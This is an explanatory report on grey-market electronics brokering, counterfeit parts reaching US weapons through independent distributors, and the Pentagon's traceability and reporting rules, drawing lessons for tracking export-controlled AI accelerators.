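# Lessons from grey-market electronics brokering for tracking AI accelerators

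## What is the grey market in electronics, and what is a chain of custody?

The grey market in electronics is the trade in genuine parts outside the channels that their makers have authorized. Much of it is legal. Equipment makers, repair shops and armed forces turn to it when the maker has sold out or stopped production. A chain of custody is an unbroken, checkable record of who held an identified item and when. Grey-market trade makes such a record hard to keep, because each resale can put a part in the hands of someone unknown to the maker.

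The US military buys many electronic parts through independent resellers. For decades it has tried to keep out counterfeits by demanding paper trails, testing and incident reports. Since October 2022, the United States has also restricted exports of AI accelerators, processors such as Nvidia's H100 that are built for the large parallel calculations of AI. Officials now want to know where those chips are after their first owners have resold, repaired or scrapped them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports with both civil and military uses, has worked on both problems. Its *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010), a study of counterfeit electronics that drew on 387 companies and organizations, concluded that parts commonly lacked traceability, the ability to follow a part's record back through every owner to its maker.

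### The channels

An electronics maker sells some of its output directly and some through authorized distributors, resellers under contract that buy their stock from the maker. An independent distributor has no such contract. It buys surplus, returned or second-hand parts wherever it can, and usually keeps an inventory. A broker is a smaller kind of independent distributor that often holds no stock and looks for a part only after finding a buyer. *Defense Supplier Base* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also lists aftermarket manufacturers as a source. These companies make replacements for discontinued parts, either with the original maker's permission or by redesigning the part without infringing the maker's rights.

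In practice the channels run into each other. BIS asked 45 authorized distributors and 53 independent distributors and brokers where they bought their parts.

| Supplier | Authorized distributors buying from it | Independent distributors and brokers buying from it |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the parts | 98% | 79% |
| Authorized distributors | 78% | 91% |
| Independent distributors | 47% | 94% |
| Brokers | 29% | 92% |
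| Internet-only sellers | 27% | 58% |
| Equipment makers | 11% | 85% |
| Contract manufacturers | 7% | 66% |

Of the authorized distributors, 58 per cent bought some parts outside the maker's supply chain, generally to fill an order they could not otherwise meet. Some assumed that those parts were legitimate and did not screen them carefully, and some bought back customers' leftover stock. The Department of Defense noted in a 2015 proposed rule that an "authorized reseller" has no obligation to obtain parts from the original manufacturer. A seller's status is therefore weak evidence about any particular part. The department's current contract clause, *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), defines a "contractor-approved supplier" as a firm that a contractor trusts but that has no agreement with the maker "for a transaction", so the same firm can be authorized for one sale and independent for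 the next.

### Why the trade exists

The military buys from independent sellers mainly because its fighter aircraft and submarines stay in service long after chip makers stop producing the parts inside them. The Pentagon calls this problem "diminishing manufacturing sources and material shortages", which the Defense Standardization Program's *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages (DMSMS)* defines as the loss, or impending loss, of manufacturers or suppliers. *Predicting Obsolescence Patterns in DMSMS for Critical Systems* (Foster, MacIntyre and Quade, 2025) lists the F-16's radar and flight controls, submarine sonar that depends on discontinued circuit boards, and missile guidance modules that engineers often have to reverse-engineer because the semiconductors are obsolete. When the maker and its distributors run out, the buyer goes to independent distributors, brokers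 or aftermarket makers. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) notes that parts from these sellers are often harder to trace to the original source.

Much of the market's supply is surplus. A contract manufacturer that orders too many chips has stock to sell, as does an equipment maker that cancels a product. Before a part goes out of production, the military may make a "life of type" purchase meant to last as long as the weapon. If it buys too many, the excess eventually needs a buyer, and if it buys too few, someone has to find more through a broker. In the BIS survey, 11 per cent of the independent distributors and brokers bought from Defense Department depots.

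Shortages of parts still in production push buyers who normally use authorized channels into the grey market. This is happening now with memory chips, where demand from AI data centres has left other buyers short. *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reported that small phone and laptop makers were testing incoming memory for fakes. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reported that the head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027.

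Export controls create a shortage by cutting off a chip's supply in one country while it remains on sale elsewhere. Middlemen can then profit from the difference in price by moving the chip from one country to the other.

### Four kinds of irregular goods

*Grey-market* goods are genuine but have left the authorized channel. For example, a contract manufacturer may sell its unused microcircuits to an independent distributor, usually without breaking any law. The 2010 BIS glossary reserves the term for legal trade. For export-controlled chips, it is more useful to use the term for both legal and illegal trade, since the same resale can be lawful to one customer and a crime to another.

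*Black-market* goods are those whose sale is itself a crime. Stolen processors sold for cash are the plain case.

*Counterfeit* goods are falsely presented as the genuine product of a lawful maker. The Air Force once bought microprocessors for the F-15's flight-control computer from a broker after the manufacturer had stopped making them. Technicians noticed extra markings and odd spacing between the characters. According to GAO's 2010 account, they found four counterfeits and installed none.

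*Diverted* goods are lawfully sold items that someone has moved to a buyer, place or use that the export terms forbid. One alleged but unproven case involves Megaspeed, a customer of Nvidia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and of chips that may have gone on to China.

These labels depend on whether the part is genuine, whether the maker authorized the sales channel, and whether the buyer is allowed to have it. Since these are separate questions, one part can carry several labels. A used microcircuit that somebody has sanded down and re-marked as new can be counterfeit even if it contains the maker's own silicon. A diverted accelerator may be genuine and may have started out with an authorized distributor, in which case neither a laboratory test nor a check on the first seller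 will expose the diversion.

The Pentagon had no common definition of "counterfeit" until 2013. GAO found in 2010 that one supply centre of the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most of the military's repair parts, counted a part as counterfeit only if it misrepresented a trademark, while another also included false claims about quality and performance. Under the 2013 definition, a counterfeit is an unauthorized copy or substitute that has been identified, marked or altered by someone other than the lawful source and is passed off as that source's authorized item. Counts of counterfeit parts from before 2013 are therefore hard to compare.

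### What a chain of custody needs

Suppose a server builder buys an accelerator in March and sells it to a data centre in June, and the data centre sells it to a dealer two years later. The chain of custody is complete only if it correctly identifies the chip and all three holders and records both handovers with their dates.

In 2010, GAO reported that the Missile Defense Agency had found a microcircuit from a broker on its hardware, and that the part's surface had been stripped and re-marked. Any paperwork that matched the new markings would have described a different part. Mixing stock has a similar effect, even without fraud. Small components often carry a code for the production lot but not for the individual piece, so once a warehouse mixes returned parts with new ones, nobody can trace the history of any single part. The Pentagon clause treats such mixing as a problem in itself and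 requires a contractor that cannot rule it out to promptly notify the government.

*The holder.* In 2012 GAO used a fictitious company to find suspect counterfeit military-grade parts for sale online, so the sellers were dealing with a customer that existed only on paper. Export regulators must also consider that a real company may belong to someone else. US rules on AI chips therefore take into account where the holder's ultimate parent is headquartered, and guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May that this requirement was already in force.

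A broker can arrange a sale without ever holding the part, and so may leave no entry in anyone's stock records. An unrecorded transfer is also hard to detect, and keeping better records afterwards cannot fill the gap. If a data centre sells its accelerator and tells no one, the record still lists the data centre as the holder, just as it would if the chip had never moved.

The defence rules allow for broken chains of custody. Under the Pentagon clause, a contractor that is neither a part's maker nor an authorized supplier for it must have processes to track the part from the original manufacturer to acceptance by the government. If it cannot track the part, it must inspect, test and authenticate it instead. This is a reasonable substitute for a weapon builder, who needs the history mainly as evidence that the part is sound. It doesn't work for an export regulator, because a test can confirm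 that a chip is a genuine H100 but not who owned it last year.

### Who wants the truth

In counterfeit control, the seller deceives the buyer, who wants the truth about the part and has it in hand to inspect, as the F-15 technicians did. In export control, the buyer and seller may both want to hide the truth. The chip works as advertised, and both sides get what they bargained for. The party with a grievance is a government that was not present at the sale and does not have the chip.

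Defence buyers have not always wanted to know about suspect parts, or at least to report them. Officials and contractors repeatedly told GAO, for its 2010 report, that fear of lawsuits kept cases out of the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), where government and industry share reports of suspect parts. In the AI trade, many people have good reason to keep honest records, including makers that could lose their licences and data-centre operators that want to keep buying. Even a barred buyer wants to know that an accelerator is genuine, but needs to hide the transfer and who holds the chip. Smugglers may therefore put up little resistance to measures that only establish a chip's identity, and those measures may catch few smugglers for the same reason.

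Some of the defence experience should still apply to AI accelerators. Records stop matching the objects they describe unless something ties the two together, even when everyone is honest. Authorized sellers buy and sell outside their authorized lines. People report less when reporting exposes them to lawsuits, and a dealer who suspects that a customer is a front has more to fear from reporting than a defence contractor that finds a bad capacitor. Even a very large customer can have little information about its suppliers. The Pentagon relies on more than 200,000 of them, and GAO (2025) found that the Pentagon's efforts to gather information had given it little insight into the vast majority.

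Other parts of the Pentagon's experience may not transfer, because the Pentagon is the customer and can refuse to pay, reject a delivery or drop a supplier. A government trying to follow exported chips is not a party to the resale and has to rely on licences, inspections and penalties. It also cannot count on a cheated buyer to report the problem.

AI accelerators are easier to track than cheaper components. Most of the counterfeits that distributors reported to BIS had a resale value between $1 and $100, which leaves little money for tracking each piece. An AI accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars, comes in a few models, and can carry a secret key that lets it prove its identity electronically. Keeping a record of each unit would be impractical for capacitors but is at least affordable for accelerators.

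### US controls on AI chips since October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed controls on advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and certain supercomputer and chipmaking uses. It widened them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Controls have generally tightened since then, with some reversals. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS loosened one control. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews applications to sell Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China and Macau case by case, subject to conditions, instead of presuming denial.

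The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the rules now in force in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule also restores licence requirements for countries in US regulatory groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

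A second control, based on how the chips are used, requires a licence anywhere in the world when the exporter or reseller knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a BIS measure that multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The requirement can also arise after the first sale, for instance if a data centre later takes on such customers.

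Before November a barred company could rent the same computing power from abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A chain of custody would have shown nothing wrong with these rentals, because the chips never changed hands. Data centres that were already serving these customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold and the list of countries may still change.

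## How did counterfeit parts reach US weapons through independent distributors?

In the cases investigators have traced, counterfeit parts reached US weapons through ordinary purchases. A contractor, or a company several steps below it, bought a part from an independent distributor without knowing who had owned it before. The evidence comes mainly from three government investigations published between 2010 and 2012. BIS surveyed the electronics supply chain, the Senate Armed Services Committee traced suspect parts back from seller to seller, and GAO bought parts online through a fictitious company.

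### The 2010 survey

The Navy's aviation command asked for the survey in June 2007 because it suspected that a growing number of counterfeit and defective parts were making its weapons less reliable. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which could legally require companies to answer, wrote a separate questionnaire of about 80 questions for each of five segments of the supply chain. It received responses from 387 companies and organizations: 83 makers of parts, 98 distributors and brokers, 32 circuit board assemblers, 121 prime contractors and subcontractors, and 53 Defense Department organizations. About 150 of them (39 per cent) had encountered counterfeit electronics between 2005 and 2008. Respondents reported 3,868 incidents in 2005 and 9,356 in 2008.

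These figures are good evidence that the problem was widespread, but weak evidence of its size. BIS counted each encounter as one incident, whether it involved one part or a thousand. It combined suspected and confirmed counterfeits because some companies could not afford the tests needed to confirm them. Its definition was broader than the industry's usual one and included genuine parts with false documents. Most organizations kept no records of counterfeit incidents, so the totals leave out an unknown number. On the other hand, the questionnaires went to every level of the supply chain, so one bad lot could be counted once for each company that handled it. Some of the increase may also reflect closer inspection. Without the total number of parts bought, the counts cannot show what share was counterfeit.

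The BIS survey helps explain how counterfeits got past so many buyers. Organizations in every segment of the supply chain relied on others to test parts and did little testing themselves, and BIS called their confidence "unfounded". Buying from a reputable seller did not guarantee genuine parts, since even the most reliable sources had found counterfeits in their own inventories. Avoiding obsolete parts did not protect buyers either, because counterfeiters were also copying the newest parts still in production.

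Returned stock created a similar problem. A customer that buys the same part from an authorized distributor and a broker can return the broker's part to the distributor, by mistake or for the refund. If the distributor restocks it with new parts, the next buyer gets a part of unknown origin from an authorized seller. BIS advised companies to screen and test returned and bought-back parts before adding them to inventory, and to destroy defective ones.

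### The Senate inquiry

The Senate Armed Services Committee, led by Carl Levin and its senior Republican, John McCain, announced its investigation in March 2011, held a hearing that November, and published its findings on 21 May 2012 as *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*.

According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012), committee staff asked a number of large defence contractors and some of their testing companies to list the suspected counterfeits they had found over two years. The companies reported about 1,800 cases. Staff traced about 100 of these back through the supply chain, using more than 100,000 pages of purchase orders, invoices, test reports and other documents. More than 70 per cent of the traced cases led to China. Almost all the others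 led to Canada or the United Kingdom, which the committee described as known resale points for Chinese parts.

The 1,800 cases covered more than a million parts from 2009 and 2010. More than 650 companies supplied them, each with its own network of suppliers, according to Stars and Stripes' *Flood of Chinese counterfeit parts put US aircraft at risk, report says* (2012). The newspaper also reported that 70 per cent of the fake parts came from China, but that figure is based on the 100 or so traced cases, and Levin did not explain at the hearing how the staff had chosen them. Even when a part was traced to China, the last seller anyone could name may not have been the person who altered it.

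The committee counted 1,800 cases in two years, while BIS counted 9,356 incidents in 2008 alone. The difference is not evidence of a decline, because the committee asked only some large contractors and laboratories, while BIS had also asked makers, distributors and military depots. Both counts include only the counterfeits that companies noticed and were willing to report.

### One set of transistors, six handovers

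In one traced case, suspect transistors ended up in the night-vision system of the SH-60B, a Navy helicopter that hunts submarines and attacks ships. Its crews also use the system to aim Hellfire missiles. Raytheon built the system with filters from a Texas subcontractor, Texas Spectrum Electronics, and the transistors were in those filters. Five other companies had owned the transistors before Texas Spectrum bought them. The table lists these companies in order, based on Levin's account at the hearing.

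| Handover | Date | Evidence of the transistors' origin |
|---|---|---|
| Huajie Electronics (Shenzhen) to Pivotal Electronics (UK) | Not given | Pivotal's later answer to the committee |
| Pivotal to E-Warehouse (California) | Not given | None mentioned |
| E-Warehouse to Thomson Broadcast (Massachusetts) | April 2008 | None mentioned |
| Thomson to Technology Conservation Group, or TCG | Not given | Thomson's description of the shipment as "e-scrap" |
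| TCG to Texas Spectrum | July 2010 | Packaging that looked original |
| Texas Spectrum to Raytheon, inside the filters | Not given | None mentioned |

Levin mentioned no certificate or test report at any of these handovers. The companies presumably exchanged invoices, but an invoice records one sale and doesn't have to identify earlier owners.

The handover to TCG, which was both a recycler and a distributor, did the most damage. Thomson sent TCG 72 pounds of miscellaneous excess inventory as scrap, with the transistors mixed in. Although the transistors had arrived as scrap, TCG relied on what appeared to be their original packaging and sold them as new.

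After the sale to Texas Spectrum, TCG offered parts from the same lot to two more customers, who both turned them down because of their condition. A laboratory working for one of these customers identified the parts as suspect counterfeits and notified TCG, which did not tell Texas Spectrum. Raytheon learned of the problem only when the committee contacted it, and wrote to the Navy on 8 September 2011. One of the three affected systems was meant to protect the crew of a helicopter aboard the USS Gridley, in the Pacific fleet.

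Raytheon required its suppliers to buy parts from the maker or an authorized dealer, or to get permission to buy elsewhere. According to Levin, the subcontractor never asked for permission. Vivek Kamath, Raytheon's head of supply chain operations, had not heard of Huajie before the investigation.

The committee could trace the transistors only as far as Shenzhen. Pivotal named Huajie as its supplier, but Chinese authorities refused to let the committee's staff into mainland China, so the staff could not visit Huajie to find out where it had got them. Fairchild Semiconductor, whose name was on the transistors, told the committee it believed they were not its devices, and the committee never established who had made them.

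The Senate staff began with a part in American hands and worked back towards China, with the cooperation of the American companies involved. A regulator looking for an exported accelerator has to work in the other direction, from the American seller towards countries where US officials may have no right to enter a warehouse or demand an invoice. The regulator most needs to see the far end of the chain, which the Senate staff could not trace.

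### Testing a few parts and trusting the rest

A buyer who does not know a part's history can test it instead. But in two other traced cases, buyers relied on tests of a few parts to accept many that nobody had examined.

L-3 Communications made cockpit displays for military aircraft, including the C-27J and C-130J cargo planes. Its display division bought memory chips from Global IC Trading Group, a California distributor, which had bought them from Hong Dark Electronic Trade in Shenzhen. The suppliers in China chose 18 chips and sent them to the distributor for testing. After those passed, L-3 received another 10,000, which its rules at the time allowed it to accept without further tests. In November 2010, L-3 noticed that the chip's failure rate had risen from 8.5 per cent to 27 per cent. By then it had installed chips from the suspect lot in more than 500 displays.

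A sample of 18 chips can be enough to detect counterfeits in a large delivery if somebody picks the chips at random. If 10 per cent of the delivery is counterfeit and the test never makes a mistake, the sample will miss every counterfeit about 15 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times). If half is counterfeit, the chance of missing them all falls to about 1 in 260,000. These odds don't apply when the seller picks the chips, because the seller can choose genuine ones, and 18 passes then don't show that the rest of the delivery is genuine.

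The second case involved the P-8A, a Boeing patrol aircraft. BAE Systems, which made its ice-detection unit, hired Tandex Test Labs in California to find about 300 chips and screen them for signs of counterfeiting. Tandex screened the first 50 and sent on the other 250 or so without inspecting them. Tandex had bought the chips from Abacus Technologies in Florida, which had bought them from an affiliate of A Access Electronics in Shenzhen. In December 2009, an ice-detection unit failed on Boeing's flight line, and one of the chips inside it had fallen out of its socket. BAE then found that this chip and dozens of others from the lot were used parts made to look new. Chips that should have been virtually identical differed in size.

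BAE had relied on Tandex, Boeing on BAE, and the Navy on Boeing. BIS had found a similar pattern across the industry. Tests of the finished equipment could not reliably catch recycled chips, because such chips may work well at first. Xilinx, which had made the recycled chips in the P-8A units, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that it would be "next to impossible to predict" how much life they had left.

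L-3 could have learned how many parts it had received from Hong Dark at least eleven months earlier by asking its distributor, Global IC. In November 2010, L-3 found out that two counterfeit lots had come from Hong Dark, and Global IC warned it about a third. L-3 did not ask what else Hong Dark had supplied until 20 October 2011, after the committee had raised the matter, and it received the answer the next day. Hong Dark had supplied L-3 divisions with more than 28,000 parts through Global IC, in nearly 30 shipments. L-3 had already identified about half of these as suspect.

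Other contractors had bought from Hong Dark too. The Air Force said Hong Dark had supplied about 84,000 suspect parts to the military supply chain, according to IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012).

### GAO's invented company

While the committee traced parts back through the supply chain, GAO investigated how easily a new buyer could find counterfeits. According to *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), GAO investigators invented a company with an owner, employees, a website and an entry in the government's register of contractors. They applied to join three online platforms that sell military-grade parts. One admitted the company without receiving all the documents it had requested, another admitted it after receiving fictitious business references, and the third refused. None of the platforms contacted the references.

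The investigators then asked for quotes on real parts that were obsolete or rare, real parts with date codes later than the end of production, and part numbers that had never existed. In total, 396 vendors replied, 334 of them in China, 25 in the United States and 37 elsewhere. For each purchase, the investigators chose the first of the lowest-priced vendors to give them enough information to complete the sale. They bought 16 parts from 13 vendors, all in China, and none of the parts was legitimate.

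An independent laboratory, SMT Corporation, examined the 12 purchases with real part numbers and classified all 12 as suspect counterfeits. A solvent test on one uncovered traces of a different manufacturer and part number. GAO did not need to test the other four because no manufacturer had ever used their part numbers.

GAO warned that its sample could not show how common counterfeits were. The test was also designed in a way that made bad parts likely. An honest seller could not have filled nine of the 16 orders, because four were for invented part numbers and five specified impossible dates. Those nine purchases show that some sellers will mark a part to match whatever the customer requests. Only the other seven orders could have been filled with genuine parts, and GAO placed those with the cheapest sellers. Some of the 25 American vendors may have had better stock, but GAO never ordered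 from them because it bought on price.

SMT also had an interest in the subject, since it sold authenticated parts to defence companies and its vice president, Thomas Sharpe, testified at the Senate hearing. But the finding does not rest on SMT alone, because the parts' makers confirmed that the altered date codes were impossible.

### Why each resale loses information

The traced cases suggest that a paper trail can degrade even when most people in the chain are honest. Each company normally knows only its own supplier and customer. To learn more, it has to ask the next company, which may have closed, lost its records or never asked its own supplier. A broker also has a reason to keep its source private, because a customer who knows the source can buy there directly. McCain described some of the middlemen in the defence trade as little more than conduits "with a phone and a desk".

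Copying makes the documents unreliable. Suppose a maker sells 1,000 chips with a certificate that gives the part number and production lot. The buyer uses 400 and sells 300 to each of two brokers, giving each a photocopy of the certificate. Each copy accurately describes the original 1,000 chips, so either broker can now sell 1,000 chips with a document that appears to cover them. A counterfeiter who gets a copy can print the same lot code on any number of used chips. A later buyer could detect the surplus only by adding up everyone's sales from that lot, and nobody has those figures.

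Buying on price favours sellers with the weakest records. Keeping documents, testing parts and turning away doubtful stock cost money, so sellers who skip these steps can charge less. If buyers cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones, the careful sellers lose the order. GAO reproduced this on a small scale when it bought from the cheapest vendors. BIS recommended changing federal purchasing rules to allow "best value" buying.

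A repair depot that urgently needs a part for a grounded aircraft may also buy from a seller it would otherwise avoid, if that seller has the part in stock. BIS reported that tight budgets and lack of time could force military buyers to use unknown sources, and advised organizations to set realistic schedules for buying parts. Shortages affect commercial buyers in the same way. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Anti Counterfeiting Task Force Whitepaper* attributes the growth of counterfeiting partly to periods of strong demand since the late 1990s, when long waits and rising prices made chips attractive to counterfeiters.

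The association also points to recycling, which gave counterfeiters a cheap supply of used chips. In July 2008, Sharpe visited Shantou, a city in southern China where businesses stripped chips from scrap circuit boards, washed them in a river and re-marked them. Some of the boards had supposedly just arrived from the United States. A chip could therefore leave the United States as scrap and return as new, with nothing linking it to its earlier use.

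A bad part can stay on the market after a buyer rejects it. Two customers rejected TCG's lot after another had accepted it, and nothing in the ordinary course of business would have stopped TCG from offering it to a fourth. When careful buyers return suspect parts, the parts tend to end up with the buyers who check least. Sharpe asked Congress to fund a repository where companies could send suspect parts for a final ruling instead of returning them to the seller.

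Between 2006 and 2010, a single company, VisionTech Components, sold counterfeit parts from China to more than 1,000 buyers, including several major defence contractors.

### Warnings that stopped along the way

Companies passed on warnings about bad parts as poorly as they passed on the parts' histories. On 16 December 2010, L-3's display division told its direct customer, the aircraft company Alenia, about the suspect memory chips. Four days later it filed a report with GIDEP, the shared database of suspect parts. Alenia supplied the displays to another division of L-3, which was the Air Force's prime contractor for the C-27J. That division told the committee that it had learned of the problem only through the investigation. It notified the Air Force on 19 September 2011, nine months after the GIDEP report and the day before the committee's staff were due to meet the Air Force's C-27J office.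 The problem affected eight aircraft, two of them in Afghanistan.

BAE told Boeing about the P-8A chips in January 2010 and recommended replacing them. In June it issued a final bulletin that described a long-term reliability concern and left the timing of repairs to the customer. Boeing's commercial division, which built the basic airframe, decided no action was necessary. Under its procedures it notified customers only of safety concerns or required maintenance, so it did not tell its customer, Boeing's defence division. The Navy heard about the chips in August 2011, after the committee began asking questions. Boeing's P-8 program manager, Charles Dabundo, said at the hearing that the chips had not created a safety risk and that the company had followed government-approved procedures. Levin answered that the decision belonged to the Navy.

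The committee found that companies had apparently not reported the vast majority of the 1,800 cases to the Defense Department or criminal authorities. In December 2011, Congress passed a law requiring contractors to report suspect parts to the government and to GIDEP within 60 days.

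## Did the Pentagon's rules on traceability and reporting work?

The Pentagon's rules probably did the most good by limiting where contractors could buy parts and making them pay for counterfeits. The duty to report suspect parts achieved less, because companies feared lawsuits and some military agencies reported almost nothing. Nobody can measure the overall effect because nobody knows what share of the military's parts was counterfeit before or after the rules. GAO had recommended tracking how often bad parts entered the supply chain, but in February 2016 it found that neither the Pentagon nor NASA had yet done so.

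### What Congress ordered

Congress created the reporting duty in December 2011, in section 818 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2012. It also told the Pentagon to define counterfeit and suspect parts and to make its larger contractors set up systems to detect and avoid them. Reporting had previously been voluntary, and Metzger and Chiow (2012), two lawyers at a firm that specializes in government contracts, noted that only 15 per cent of the roughly 1,800 cases in the Senate inquiry had reached GIDEP.

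Congress tried to reassure companies that were afraid of being sued. The statute, reproduced in *NDAA FY2012 Sec 818 Counterfeit* (2017), protects a contractor from civil liability for filing a written report if it made "a reasonable effort" to find out whether the item contained counterfeit parts.

The government reimburses contractors' costs under many defence contracts, so a contractor could bill it for replacing a counterfeit. Section 818 also made the cost of counterfeit parts and the resulting repairs "unallowable", so the contractor has to pay it. Congress amended this provision a year later, in a section reprinted in Wifcon's *Contractor Responsibilities in Regulations Relating to Detection and Avoidance*. GAO reported in 2016 that the Pentagon would still pay if it had approved the contractor's detection system, had supplied the part itself, and had received notice within 60 days.

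The Pentagon took nearly five years to turn the law into a full set of rules. It issued a policy for its own agencies in April 2013, a rule on contractors' detection systems in May 2014, and a rule on where contractors could buy in August 2016. In the last rule, the Department of Defense (2016) replaced "trusted supplier" with "contractor-approved supplier", which made it clearer that the contractor decided which suppliers to trust. Congress later made a similar change to section 818, according to a summary by ERAI, a company that collects reports of problem parts. A commentary in the National Law Review described the new clauses as close to strict liability (liability without fault), because contractors had to vouch for their suppliers.

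The rules are still in force. In 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, rewrote its procurement regulations under an executive order to keep only provisions that statute requires or that are essential to sound procurement. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, in effect since 1 February, keeps both counterfeit-parts clauses. This is weak evidence that they work, since section 818 requires much of their content.

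### Where contractors may buy

The first clause, *Sources of Electronic Parts*, sets an order in which contractors must look for parts.

| Seller | When the contractor may use it | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|---|
| The maker, its authorized suppliers, or sellers that buy only from them | First choice, if the part is in production or in stock | Buy here |
| A supplier that the contractor has approved | The part is out of production and out of stock with the first group | Vet the supplier under industry standards, take responsibility for the part's authenticity, and accept government review |
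| Anyone else | Neither group can supply the part | Promptly notify the government in writing, inspect and test the part, and keep the results |

In addition to this order, the clause requires contractors to trace parts, or to test those they cannot fully trace. The steps in the last row also apply if a subcontractor refuses to accept the clause or the contractor cannot rule out used stock.

The 2016 rule replaced "or" with "and", so a contractor can turn to a supplier it has approved only when a part is both out of production and out of stock. On a plain reading, a contractor facing a six-month wait for a chip that is still in production cannot buy it from a broker it trusts. It has to wait or use the option in the last row, which requires notice and tests.

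Contractors must trace or test even the parts they draw from military depots, although they can charge the government for the testing. If one of these parts turns out to be counterfeit, the government replaces it free of charge.

The second clause, the Department of Defense's *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), applies to contractors subject to the federal Cost Accounting Standards, which are generally large. They need a system that covers 12 areas, including staff training, testing, traceability, and checking GIDEP before buying. If a contractor lacks an acceptable system, the Pentagon may withhold payments or reject its whole purchasing system.

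Contractors must report a part as soon as they have reason to suspect it. The clause defines a suspect part as one for which credible evidence gives "reasonable doubt" that it is authentic. Contractors may not return a suspect part to the seller until someone determines that it is genuine. The return ban helps keep rejected parts from reaching the buyers who check least, but it cannot stop a seller from offering the rest of a bad lot to someone else, as TCG did with the transistors.

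### What the industry standards ask

The clauses leave most of the technical detail to industry standards, chiefly those of SAE International, an aerospace and automotive standards body. Each standard covers a different part of the supply chain.

AS5553 is for organizations that buy parts and build them into equipment, such as equipment makers and repair shops. The latest revision, SAE International's *AS5553E Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2025), dates from 13 November 2025. Under the standard, buyers take more precautions where a failure would matter more, and pass the requirements on to their suppliers. The Pentagon adopted it in 2009, but the Defense Logistics Agency told GAO that it relied on other standards because it buys individual parts and does not build systems.

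SAE International's *AS6081A Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2023) sets out how independent distributors should choose reliable sources, judge the risk of passing on a counterfeit, and control and report suspect parts. A companion standard, SAE International's *AS6496A Counterfeit Electronic, Electrical and Electromechanical Parts* (2024), covers distributors acting as authorized distributors. Only one paragraph of it applies when a distributor acts as a broker.

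SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) specifies test procedures for laboratories and minimum training for the people who carry them out. It applies once a buyer has decided to use parts with an "unknown chain of custody". The current version is the *Test Methods Standard* (2018).

No single test catches every kind of counterfeit, so laboratories have to choose a combination. Under SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016), a laboratory sets limits on cost and time, then picks the sequence of tests that covers as many known counterfeit defects as possible within those limits. Laboratories cannot choose tests this way at the highest level of risk. The method does not address how well tests detect tampered chips.

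Recent data suggest that a contractor should not rely on electrical tests alone. In *2025 Annual Report*, Damir Akhoundov of ERAI writes that 24 per cent of the suspect counterfeits that companies reported in 2025 had passed an electrical test and 12 per cent had failed one. The reports for the rest gave no result, so two in three suspect parts with a reported result had passed.

That proportion is not a reliable pass rate. ERAI classes parts that fail only an electrical test as "nonconforming", not as suspect counterfeits, which removes some failures from the count, but companies often leave successful tests out of their reports. Even so, the result is as expected for recycled chips.

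Laboratories also vary in how well they identify counterfeits. One large contractor sent samples of defective parts to its own laboratories and to outside ones to compare their results. Commercial, government and university laboratories later joined the exercise. NASA officials told GAO that their laboratories took part because they lacked confidence in outside ones.

### Fewer counterfeits or fewer reports?

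The best evidence on the reporting rule comes from GAO's 2016 audit, *Counterfeit Parts*, which found 526 reports of suspect counterfeits in GIDEP for fiscal years 2011 to 2015. The annual number fell from 261 to 43. The table groups GAO's figures by who filed the reports.

| Fiscal year | Independent distributors and test laboratories | Equipment makers | Government agencies | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
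| 2011 | 224 | 27 | 2 | 8 | 261 |
| 2012 | 15 | 76 | 26 | 9 | 126 |
| 2013 | 16 | 26 | 7 | 3 | 52 |
| 2014 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 6 | 44 |
| 2015 | 14 | 24 | 5 | 0 | 43 |

Defence agencies and contractors told GAO that attention from Congress in 2011 and 2012 had led contractors to search their inventories, where they found old counterfeits. They said contractors had since found fewer new ones, partly because they had become stricter about which independent distributors they used.

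The less encouraging possibility is that people were still finding counterfeits but not reporting them. GAO thought this was likely at the government's own agencies, especially the Defense Logistics Agency, which filed only nine reports in five years. The Army, the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency filed none and said they relied on their contractors to report.

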